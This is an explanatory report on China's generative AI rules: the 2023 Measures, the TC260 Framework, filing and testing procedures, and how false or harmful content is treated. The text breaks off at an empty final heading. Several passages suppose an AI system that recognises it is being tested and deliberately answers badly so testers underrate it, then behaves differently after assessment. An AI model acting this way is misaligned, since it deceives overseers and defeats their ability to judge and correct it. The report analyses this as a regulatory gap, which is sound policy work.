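# China's rules on false AI content and loss of control

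## What are these rules, and which of them are binding?

China regulates generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) mainly by controlling what these systems may show the public. The central text is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, 2023; "the 2023 Measures"). It has the force of law and makes any company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China responsible for what the chatbot generates, including false statements. The AI Safety Governance Framework has three versions (2024, 2025 and 2026), none of which is binding. It covers a much wider range of risks, from terrorists learning about weapons from a chatbot to AI systems that people can no longer stop.

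The law deals with content, while loss of control is so far mostly covered by guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, attribute this to the Communist Party's priorities. They argue that control over politically sensitive content has driven the binding AI rules until now, and they expect it to remain the priority even as Chinese experts pay more attention to large-scale dangers.

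### The regulator and the standards committee

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It led the work on the 2023 Measures, which its director signed along with the heads of six other bodies: the state planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator.

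TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, turns broad legal duties into things engineers can check, and it publishes the Framework. It formally belongs to the standards system, since the Standardization Administration formed it, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). But Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC, and the official notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) supports them, as it says TC260 prepared the latest version under the CAC's guidance. Alibaba and Huawei are among the contributors to the 2025 version, so firms often help develop the ideas behind standards they may later have to follow.

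### The order of legal force

How binding a Chinese text is depends on who issued it, and its title is a poor guide to that. The 2023 Measures and the Internet Information Services Measures, the basic regulation of online services since 2000, both have "Measures" (办法) in their titles, but the older text ranks higher. CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) describes the older text as an administrative regulation, the kind issued by the State Council (China's cabinet), whereas the CAC and its partner ministries issued the 2023 Measures.

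| Instrument | Issuer | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The national legislature or its standing committee | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Yes, within the statutes |
| Departmental regulation, such as the 2023 Measures | The CAC and ministries | Yes, within the two ranks above |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The national standards authorities | Yes, on the technical points it covers |
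| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards authorities | No, unless a binding rule or a contract refers to it |
| Guidance: GB/Z documents, TC260's own technical documents, the Framework | The standards authorities or TC260 | No |

GB is short for the Chinese term for "national standard"; GB/T marks a recommended standard and GB/Z a guidance document. A departmental regulation gets its authority from the statutes above it, so the 2023 Measures open by naming four: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the law on scientific and technological progress. Mandatory standards are technical documents, but they bind much as regulations do. Article 10 of the draft in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026) would require every online information service to meet the mandatory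 standards that apply to it.

The lowest-ranking documents are labelled less consistently. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, lists GB/Z 185-2026 as a recent Chinese standard, though the Z means it is guidance. It covers identities for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The first set of safety requirements for chatbots, TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), has no GB number and is labelled on its cover as a technical document of the committee. The notice announcing the third version of the Framework also mentions no standard number.

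Guidance can still matter a good deal to a company. In a state television interview two days after the third version appeared, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said that the Framework is not mandatory but that regulators can measure a company against it when they supervise it. He added that firms that follow it voluntarily should earn more trust from customers (陈, 2026, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, an edited web version of the interview). This is one scholar's account of what regulators may do. A penalty would still need a basis in a binding rule, but a provider accused of breaking a vague duty, such as taking "effective measures", would be in a weaker position if it had ignored the official list of suitable measures.

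Guidance also tends to become law, and the clearest case is the labelling of AI-generated content. TC260 issued a voluntary labelling guide in August 2023. In March 2025 the CAC issued binding labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, supplies the technical detail.

Sheehan and Singer expect something similar of the Framework. They compare it with the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, but think the Chinese system will turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Four months after the first version, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer also cite the labelling standards as early results, but these are weaker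 evidence than they seem, because the CAC was already seeking comment on a draft regulation and a draft mandatory standard on labelling in the month the first Framework came out. The later call for help with a risk-grading standard is better evidence, but it is only an early step towards a binding rule.

### From older online controls to the latest drafts

China could put the 2023 Measures together in about three months because it already had many of the rules and procedures they needed. In 2022 it had begun to enforce rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide which posts or videos a user sees next. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for techniques that generate or alter text, images, voices and video, followed in January 2023. Both sets of rules hold the company behind a service responsible for the information its technology spreads. The algorithm rules also created a filing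 system for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Article 17 of the 2023 Measures requires generative AI services with that capacity to file through the same system and undergo a security assessment. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, regard these two steps as the core of the regime. As an example of the older rules' effect, they report that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the 2023 Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services and pointed their developers to the deep synthesis rules.

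The authorities loosened the text between the draft and the final version. Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a law firm's marked-up comparison, shows that the draft applied to developing or using generative AI products to serve the public. The final text applies only to services, and it expressly excludes companies, universities and research institutes that build or use the technology without offering it to the public. A model that is never offered to the public is therefore outside the main binding text, regardless of how it behaves.

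The main dates since then, with the drafts that are still open:

- 11 April 2023: the CAC publishes the draft of the 2023 Measures.
- 10 July 2023: the CAC and its six partners issue the final text, in force from 15 August.
- 29 February 2024: TC260 publishes its safety requirements for generative AI services.
- 9 September 2024: TC260 releases Framework 1.0.
- March 2025: the CAC issues the labelling measures, in force from 1 September.
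- 15 September 2025: TC260 releases Framework 2.0, a date that SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) records.
- 28 October 2025: the legislature amends the Cybersecurity Law and adds an article on AI, in force from 1 January 2026.
- 3 July 2026: the CAC reopens consultation on a full rewrite of the Internet Information Services Measures, with a new section on AI services. Comments closed on 2 August, and UDN's *大陸修網路信息管理辦法 言論、帳號、AI全面納管* found no sign of adoption later that month.
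- 15 July 2026: interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, such as companion chatbots, take effect (the 2026 companion rules).
- 14 September 2026: TC260 releases Framework 3.0.
- 26 November 2026: the National Data Administration, a separate agency, publishes draft opinions on data rules for AI. Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026) gives 6 December as the deadline for comments.

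The list does not include a general AI law. The State Council put one on its legislative plan in June 2023, and observers once expected it in 2024, according to MoFo Tech's *China’s “Local-First” AI Ecosystem*. Instead, China continued to issue narrow rules for one technology or use at a time, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) calls a "small-incision" approach. In its 2026 plan, the State Council promises to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but no AI law is among the fourteen drafts due to go to the legislature, according to the translation in the National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

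On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning commission, again promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported his remarks, noted that China still had no national statute devoted to AI. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports the votes from a session of the legislature's standing committee that ended three days later. The only AI item it lists is the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The standing committee normally reads a bill three times, with months between readings, so the 2023 Measures will probably remain the main binding text on generative AI well into 2027.

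### Falsehood, deception and three kinds of duty

The terms "falsehood", "inaccuracy" and "hallucination" have different meanings, and a rule that covers one may not cover the others. A falsehood is a statement that does not match the facts, whatever its cause, such as a chatbot's claim that a mayor has resigned when she is still in office. An inaccuracy is a smaller fault, a wrong detail in a broadly correct statement, such as the wrong month for her election. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. The standard example is a court judgment, complete with parties and case number, that no court ever gave. Language models hallucinate because they compose text that is likely to follow from what came before, and likely text is not always true.

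To deceive is to lead someone into a false belief on purpose, or because the false belief serves some end. An AI system deceives its testers if it recognises that it is being tested and answers badly so that they will think it weaker than it is. This differs from a hallucination, even if the wrong answers are identical. Deception also does not require a false statement. A shop's chatbot can mislead a customer by truthfully reporting a thousand sales of a kettle this week but omitting that most of the buyers returned it.

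Lawmakers can address these problems in three ways. A content duty restricts what an output may contain, whatever anyone intended. For example, Article 4 of the 2023 Measures bans generating several kinds of content, including "false and harmful information". A duty of effort requires suitable steps towards a result, and a provider does not breach it merely by failing to achieve that result. Article 4 also imposes a duty of this kind by requiring effective measures against discrimination, from the choice of training data onwards, so one biased answer does not prove a breach. A conduct rule restricts how someone influences or misleads other people, and often depends partly on their purpose or the effect. For instance, the July 2026 draft on internet services would ban using multiple accounts to manufacture false trending topics. This ban would apply to the operation as a whole, so an investigator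 would not have to show that each post was untrue.

Suppose a chatbot invents a safety recall of a brand of baby milk. Under a content duty, the inspector needs to compare the output with the facts and assess the harm. Under a duty of effort, the inspector checks the provider's records to see what it tested, what it filtered and how fast it acted on complaints. Under a conduct rule, the inspector would have to find out whether anyone was trying to mislead parents, or at least whether the service worked in a way that misled them. An ordinary hallucination may well meet neither condition.

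Real texts mix these types of duty. The National Data Administration's draft of November 2026 would impose a content duty by telling AI companies not to generate content that the law prohibits. But according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), a company that has obeyed the law and taken reasonable and necessary measures could cite this as grounds for reducing or removing its liability, so the content duty would in effect become partly a duty of effort.

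The rules are harder to apply to the system that fails its test on purpose. Its wrong answers leave the testers with a false belief about the system, and of the three kinds of rule, only a conduct rule is designed to address that. A ban on false and harmful information barely covers these answers, because they may be about school chemistry and harm nobody who reads them. The provider may also have taken every reasonable step to make the system's answers accurate.

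## What does the 2023 regulation require about true and accurate content?

Article 4(4) of the April 2023 draft of the Measures would have required generated content to be "true and accurate" (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). Under that rule, a chatbot's wrong answer about school chemistry would have been a breach. The final text replaces the rule with Article 4(5), which requires effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable, so a provider can comply even if its chatbot still makes mistakes. But Article 4(1) still bans outright the generation of content that the law forbids, including "false and harmful information". How much false content remains illegal depends mostly on what that phrase covers.

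### From a result to an effort

The draft required content to be true and accurate (应当真实准确), so any false answer would have broken the rule. It also required providers to take measures to prevent false information. The lawyer Cai Peng's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023), a side-by-side table of the two versions, shows that the final regulation dropped the first requirement and kept only a duty to take measures. Providers must now take effective measures to improve (提高) accuracy and reliability, and the text sets no level that accuracy has to reach.

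The word "effective" is new, however, and it means that results still matter to some extent, since a filter that catches nothing is not effective. A provider under investigation would probably want evidence that its error rate had fallen, though it would not have to show that every answer was right.

Article 4(5) also ties the measures to the type of service, so a service that answers medical questions presumably needs stronger checks than one that writes bedtime stories. This partly answers an objection that Matt Sheehan raised in April 2023 in *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a DigiChina forum of specialists on the draft. He thought that "true and accurate" made sense for language models but not for AI-generated images. A picture of a dragon, for example, has no obvious standard of accuracy.

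Other clauses changed too, mostly in the same direction:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate; measures to prevent false information (4(4)) | Effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability (4(5)) |
| Banned falsehood | False information (4(1)) | False and harmful information, within a list of content that laws and administrative regulations forbid (4(1)) |
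| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (7(4)) | Effective measures to improve all four (7(4)) |
| Responsibility for output | Producer of the content that the product generates (5) | Producer of online information content, in accordance with law (9) |
| Over-reliance on the service | Measures to protect all users (10) | Measures to protect minors (10) |
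| Faulty output | Filter whatever breaks the Measures; retrain within three months (15) | Stop, remove, retrain and report when the content is illegal; no deadline (14) |

*Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, concludes that the new accuracy clause reduces the provider's responsibility "to a certain extent". That qualification is sensible because some other duties grew. The final text requires providers to report illegal content to the authorities, which the draft did not. Article 4, which addressed providers in the draft, now also applies to users.

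### Does a statement have to be harmful as well as false?

The draft banned 虚假信息, "false information", whether or not it did any harm. The final text bans 虚假有害信息, literally "false harmful information". Chinese can put two adjectives side by side without a conjunction, so the phrase may mean information that is both false and harmful, or it may be shorthand for "false information and harmful information". Under the second reading, the final text would still ban false information that does no harm.

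The punctuation slightly favours the view that content must be both false and harmful to be banned. The clause separates many of its banned categories with the comma that Chinese uses for lists, but not "false" and "harmful". However, it also has no comma between "obscene" and "pornographic", and it is hard to believe that the drafters wanted inspectors to prove those separately.

The drafting history is better evidence that Article 4(1) does not ban every false statement. The CAC added a word to a phrase that had covered every falsehood, which would have been pointless if falsehood alone were still enough for a ban. Article 4(5) supports the same conclusion, because a duty merely to improve accuracy would add almost nothing if Article 4(1) already banned every false statement.

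The end of the sentence seems to narrow the ban further. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), an English translation of the official page, the list closes with "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". The listed categories are therefore examples of what higher-ranking rules already forbid. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which reproduces a translation by China Law Translate, has the same structure, but it omits the Chinese text's 不得生成 ("must not generate") and so loses the ban. On a strict reading of the closing phrase, an inspector should be able to name a statute or State Council regulation that the false statement breaks.

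Some Chinese commentators read the ban more broadly. *生成式人工智能虚假信息风险与治理研究*, a journal article on false information from generative AI, describes the Measures as clearly forbidding people to generate false information with these systems. Its abstract does not mention harm or argue for leaving it out. The official questions and answers on the final text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问* (2023), name the spread of "false information" among the problems that prompted the rules, but repeat "false and harmful information" when they set out the ban. This fits a regulator that is concerned about false information in general but bans only the harmful kind. On balance, the ban seems to cover false information only if it is also harmful.

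If a chatbot gives the wrong month for a mayor's election, the error concerns only Article 4(5). An invented safety recall of baby milk is much more likely to breach Article 4(1), since it could frighten parents and ruin a company. An invented court judgment is harder to classify because it might make one litigant lose a case without harming anyone else. The text is unclear on whether private loss is enough to breach Article 4(1), and on whether the harm must have happened or need only be likely.

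The ban in Article 4(1) is otherwise strict, because a provider breaks it by generating the content. On paper, one answer to one user is enough, even if nobody publishes it. Truth is also no defence to most of the listed prohibitions. The list includes harming the nation's image and inciting separatism, and a speaker could do either with accurate statements. Article 4(1)forbids particular kinds of content, including some falsehoods, and does not set a general rule about honesty.

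### From training data to retraining

Article 7 of the Measures requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, and to take effective measures to improve the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. The draft had required providers to be able to guarantee these qualities. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who was then on OpenAI's board, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the draft might push Chinese teams to build better filters, but would more likely leave them short of usable data and struggling to keep up with foreign competitors. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, report similar doubts from Chinese industry and lawyers, who asked how anyone could verify data from the open internet or from other AI systems.

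A model trained only on true sentences can still combine parts of them into a false one. Better training data under Article 7 can therefore reduce one cause of error, but the provider still needs other measures to satisfy Article 4(5).

Article 8 covers annotation, in which people label examples or rate a model's answers to train the model. This affects truthfulness because a rater who prefers a confident wrong answer to "I don't know" trains the model to present guesses as fact. Providers must write clear and workable rules for annotators, train them, and check samples of their work for accuracy. The final text adds an assessment of annotation quality and a provision that training should make annotators more aware of the law. These checks cover the annotators' work, so a provider that passes them may still have a chatbot that makes things up.

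Once the service is running, Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a "producer of online information content". The term comes from the older Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem. As the law firm Zhong Lun (2024) summarises them, the Provisions bar a producer from making, copying or publishing illegal information, such as content that endangers national security, and require it to take measures against "bad" information, such as vulgar material or content that stirs up discrimination. Zhong Lun regards ChatGPT as both a producer and a platform, which would add the platform's duties to review content, patrol for problems and deal with rumours. At the least, a provider cannot treat its chatbot's answers as someone else's speech, though it is for the courts to decide what the provider owes to a person injured by a false answer.

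The draft also held a company responsible for content when it only supplied an API, the interface through which other firms build a model into their own products. Toner found this "appealingly simple" but expected trouble, because the developer would be liable for choices its customers made about their apps. The final text still covers companies that supply APIs, now through the definition of a provider in Article 22. It does not divide responsibility between the developer and the firm that runs the app. China Policy's mid-2023 briefing *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI* reports that Tian Ye, a law scholar at Tianjin University, had asked for categories that would do so.

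Article 10 requires providers to publish which users, occasions and purposes their service is meant for, and to guide users towards a "scientific" and lawful use of it. This guidance could help with hallucinations, since a false answer does the most damage when the reader has no reason to doubt it. The draft also required measures to prevent any user from relying too heavily on generated content. Zhu Geda, a prosecutor cited by China Policy, objected that professionals already used these systems as tools, and wanted the clause removed or limited to recreational services. The final version limits it to minors, so an adult who trusts a chatbot's invented legal advice gets only the general guidance.

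Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. The final article keeps the draft's duty to stop generation, although Duan and colleagues treat it as deleted. The draft applied to any output that did not meet its requirements, which included truth and accuracy, so any error a user reported could have started a three-month deadline for retraining. The final article applies to illegal content and sets no deadline for retraining. A harmless hallucination therefore no longer triggers these duties, though users can still complain under Article 15, which requires the provider to handle complaints and tell people the outcome.

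The missing deadline matters more for a language model than for a website, because a model doesn't store a false claim in one place where an editor could delete it like a sentence on a web page. Further training may suppress one wording of the claim while leaving the model able to produce another.

### Services outside the rules

The Measures do not cover research or in-house use. For example, they do not apply to a bank whose staff use a chatbot to draft memos, even if the chatbot misstates a regulation. Duan and colleagues see this as a considerable relief for developers and for companies that want to use the technology internally.

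Commentators disagreed about how far the draft applied to research, a question the final wording settles. The common English translation suggested that the draft covered research and development as well as public services. Sun and Zeng called this misleading and read the whole article as conditional on providing services to the public. Toner noted that Article 2 mentioned research, while every later article referred to products and services.

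The final text still does not define "the public". Sun and Zeng had asked whether a service to the public included one licensed to a single company for internal use, one open only to certain public institutions, one tailored to individual clients, or an open-source model that anyone could download. The text resolves the question of internal use fairly clearly. It is less clear on services tailored to business clients, particularly if those clients offer the model to their own customers. A downloadable model might count as a service to the public, or only as a component of services that other people offer.

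Under Article 2, any separate state provisions on using generative AI for news publishing, film-making or artistic creation take priority over the regulation. The regulation also applies to foreign services that reach users in mainland China. If one breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to notify the relevant bodies to take technical and other measures. Duan and colleagues expect this to mean blocking access. They add that a Chinese company that builds a foreign model into a public product must itself comply.

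### Why the CAC softened the draft

Huang and Curl (2023), in *Decoding China’s Ambitious Generative AI Regulations*, observed that the CAC's previous rules had focused on harmful outputs that threatened national security, while the draft also demanded accuracy. Many of the objections concerned this new demand. Kimball Chen, a student editor who wrote for the DigiChina forum, argued that it would make companies spend more than their Western rivals on moderating data and outputs, and might deter them from releasing products at all. Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University, called it impractical to expect developers to verify the accuracy of training data. China Policy reports that Wang Bin of Nankai University thought a young industry would inevitably have some bad side effects, which the state should tolerate.

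Zan Lingxiao, who works at a district prosecutor's office, raised a different objection. Zan argued that neither the training data nor the output needed to be true and accurate, and that the law should instead punish people who use generated content to spread misinformation. This would have largely replaced a duty to ensure accurate content with a rule about how people use it. The CAC moved only slightly in that direction. It made Article 4 apply to users but kept the ban on generating the content.

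The state newspaper China Daily (2023) also criticized the draft, writing a day before the consultation closed that the industry was likely to bear "heavy transaction and social costs" under it. Not everyone wanted looser rules, though. China Policy also quotes Fang Binxing, who helped build China's internet censorship system and feared that AI-generated content could manipulate users and so threaten the state. Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher, warned that the technology was already developing faster than the state could manage its effects.

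The official questions and answers do not explain the change to the accuracy clause. They cite an instruction from Xi Jinping to value general-purpose AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks, and they describe the regulatory approach as "inclusive and prudent", a phrase the draft did not use. Duan and colleagues say more specifically that the final text drew on feedback from industry and took fuller account of what the technology could not yet do. A news report that Backer (2023) reproduces adds that China's economy was recovering slowly from pandemic restrictions and that the authorities had signalled an end to their long crackdown on technology companies.

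The other ministries may also have influenced the changes. The CAC issued the draft alone, and its six partners, including the ministries of science and industry, joined it only for the final text. Sun and Zeng noted during the consultation that promoting AI was the job of those ministries, not of the CAC, and expected the agencies to compete as well as coordinate. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, likewise contrasts the control-heavy draft from one agency with the abrupt turn towards innovation in the text from seven. This suggests that the ministries had some influence, but the dates don't confirm it. The CAC adopted the Measures at an internal meeting on 23 May 2023, only thirteen days after comments closed. The new wording may have been in place by then, or it may have been added later, while the other bodies were giving their consent. Whoever argued for the changes inside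 the government, the consultation probably had some effect, because the changes closely match the objections.

### No definition of "accurate" or "harmful"

Article 22 defines generative AI technology, providers and users, but not accuracy, reliability or harmful information. When the regulation was still a draft, Chen asked whether an answer has to be complete to be true, a question the final text leaves open. A chatbot that omits a medicine's dangerous side effect could leave the reader worse off than one that makes an obvious error. The journal article on false information also finds that the regulation lacks detail about who supervises false content, what their duties are, and what liability follows.

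Earlier rules on online content help define "harmful" for familiar categories such as terrorism or obscenity. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the draft's lists of prohibited content echoed the CAC's earlier rules for other kinds of online content. Providers and regulators therefore had years of practice to draw on. The final text's reference to laws and administrative regulations is further reason to look to other rules for the meaning of "harmful". Those rules are less help with an original false statement about a company or a disease, where a provider still has to guess how much harm would count. They don't help define "accurate" either, because a list of banned content can't show how reliable a chatbot should be.

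Another reply is that the vagueness is deliberate and useful. Duan and colleagues describe the Measures as a kind of basic law for generative AI, on which regulators and standards bodies can build more detailed rules for particular industries and risks. Article 16 requires the authorities to write such rules. A fixed accuracy threshold would suit few services and soon be out of date. But this flexibility also favours the regulator, which can decide after an incident that a provider's measures were not effective, and the provider has no numerical threshold to cite in its defence.

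Later standards have supplied some of the missing detail. *Cybersecurity Technology*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the final national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The translators note that it gives much more detail on good practice than an earlier draft. They also question how far anyone can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

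## How are providers tested, and how are the rules enforced?

A company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the public in mainland China first assesses it in-house, then files it with the CAC, and in practice waits for the CAC to accept the filing before launch. Inspections and penalties come later. The 2023 Measures describe these steps briefly and without figures. The figures come from TC260-003, a technical document from TC260 dated February 2024, and GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that followed it in 2025. Both set a pass mark for harmful content but not for factual accuracy.

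### From finished model to public service

According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the filing duty in Article 17 of the Measures in practice covers nearly every chatbot and image generator open to the public, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses. The article draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

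Formally, generative AI providers still file under the 2022 algorithm filing system. That system gave a company ten working days after launching a recommendation service to submit its details, so the filing could not delay the launch. For generative AI, the CAC added another procedure, which lawyers call the large-model filing. Bit Wise describes the older filing as largely a formality and the new one as much harder, because officials also test the model.

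For the large-model filing, the provider submits a report on its security assessment, its service agreement, its rules for annotators, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) explains how to prepare the report. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. For each requirement, it records that the service conforms, that it does not conform or that the requirement does not apply, and attaches evidence. If the provider did the assessment itself, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the people in charge of the overall assessment and the legal part of it.

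A service does not automatically fail the assessment if it fails an item. The provider can show that a different measure achieves the same effect, or explain how it plans to meet the requirement later. The report then concludes that the service partly meets the requirements. TC260-003 does not specify whether the CAC should accept such a filing.

The provider also opens test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, so that officials can question the chatbot before its public release. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC hands this testing to outside agencies. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the provider adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. The CAC does not publish its questions, but all the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected them to focus mainly on banned content.

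Scholars disagree on whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now only have to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan says regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety. The interviews mostly support Sheehan. A provider that cannot launch until an official accepts its filing needs permission, whatever the procedure is called. But the CAC publishes only successful filings, so it is hard to tell how often officials withhold permission. One lawyer thought a provider could not really fail, because it could always change the model and try again.

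The process may have become quicker since then. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' costs. In February 2026 officials in Beijing said filings there took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

The register held 190 filings in August 2024. It had grown to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and to 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a separate local registration, which is open to products that directly call a model already on file, for example through an API. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de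 IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures count neither models nor companies. The figures are also little help in judging how strict the tests are, because nobody outside the CAC knows how many applications have stalled.

Once an application is live, it must display the name of the model behind it and the filing or registration number. The provider has to monitor what users type, employ enough staff to supervise the service, and reassess the model after an important update. Article 19 of the Measures lets regulators inspect the service. The provider must then explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and give the inspectors technical help (Covington, 2023).

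TC260 added guidance on emergencies in September 2025. The guidance grades incidents into four levels and asks providers to report the more serious ones immediately in some cases. According to Mondaq, this applies when an incident occurs five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users, or could have a bad effect on society. A large data leak or output that gravely violates "socialist core values" can count as such an incident.

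### The 31 risks, and the two that concern inaccuracy

The national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), has applied since 1 November 2025. As a GB/T standard, it is only recommended. But its introduction lists supporting the filing process as one of its purposes, so a provider that ignored it would probably struggle to get a chatbot accepted.

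Both texts list the same 31 risks, in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
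| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, useless answers |

The standard lists false and harmful information in its group on core values, alongside subversion and terrorism, and the category applies to every service. The wording matches the ban in Article 4 of the Measures. The standard doesn't define the phrase further or specify how much harm a false statement must do to qualify.

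The standard lists inaccuracy in itself as a risk only in the last group. This risk is content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception", and it arises when a provider uses generative AI for a service with higher safety needs. The standard's examples are critical infrastructure, automatic control, medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. The list therefore covers a medical chatbot that recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, but not a general chatbot that gives the wrong boiling point of water, at least if the error is harmless.

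This boundary is less clear when people ask general chatbots about their symptoms or savings. The standard doesn't specify whether a general chatbot becomes a medical information service when it answers a medical question. Even if the chatbot doesn't, the categories of harm to health and harm to reputation apply to all services, so they could still cover a dangerous answer or a false accusation. The gap is mainly for errors that harm nobody in particular, such as incorrect chemistry or invented history.

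The accuracy test also partly measures agreement, because "mainstream perception" (主流认知) means what most people, or perhaps most authorities, believe. This works well for facts like the boiling point of water, but it might pass a chatbot that repeats a popular misconception and fail one that correctly reports a surprising new finding.

In TC260-003, the appendix listing the 31 risks is normative, meaning it is part of the requirements. The 2025 standard includes the list and most of the test methods "for reference". However, its main text still requires at least 90% of generated content to be free of the listed risks, so a provider can hardly ignore the list.

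TC260-003 also told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the warning. Neither text contains a check for a system that deceives its testers. Such a system could answer acceptably during the assessment and differently afterwards. The standard requires regular monitoring after launch, which might catch the later answers if they were harmful, but not if they were just wrong.

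### The questions and the pass marks

The provider tests its service's answers with a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers every medium and language the service offers. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, core values and discrimination, needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 risks needs at least 20. These minimums total 1,130 questions, and the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. It should update the bank at least once a month.

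The assessors then draw at least 1,000 questions at random, put them to the model and read the answers by hand. They also check the answers to at least 1,000 questions with software, which looks for keywords or uses a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks in both checks. The main figures are the same in the 2024 and 2025 texts:

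| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, read by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, read by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
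| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

A chatbot could avoid producing almost any harmful content by refusing every awkward question, but it would be useless. To prevent models from passing this way, the national standard calls for two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse because they are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content. The other contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as on sex, age, occupation and health. When 300 questions are sampled from each bank, the model has to refuse at least 285 of those it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer.

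The test of questions that the model should answer measures only whether it answers, so a wrong date for a famous battle counts the same as the right one. The texts also don't explain how to count "I don't know". If assessors treat it as a refusal, a chatbot that often admits ignorance could fail, while one that guesses would pass. This would encourage guessing and so more hallucinations, though the effect is probably modest because the test allows 5% refusals.

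### What a 90% pass shows about accuracy

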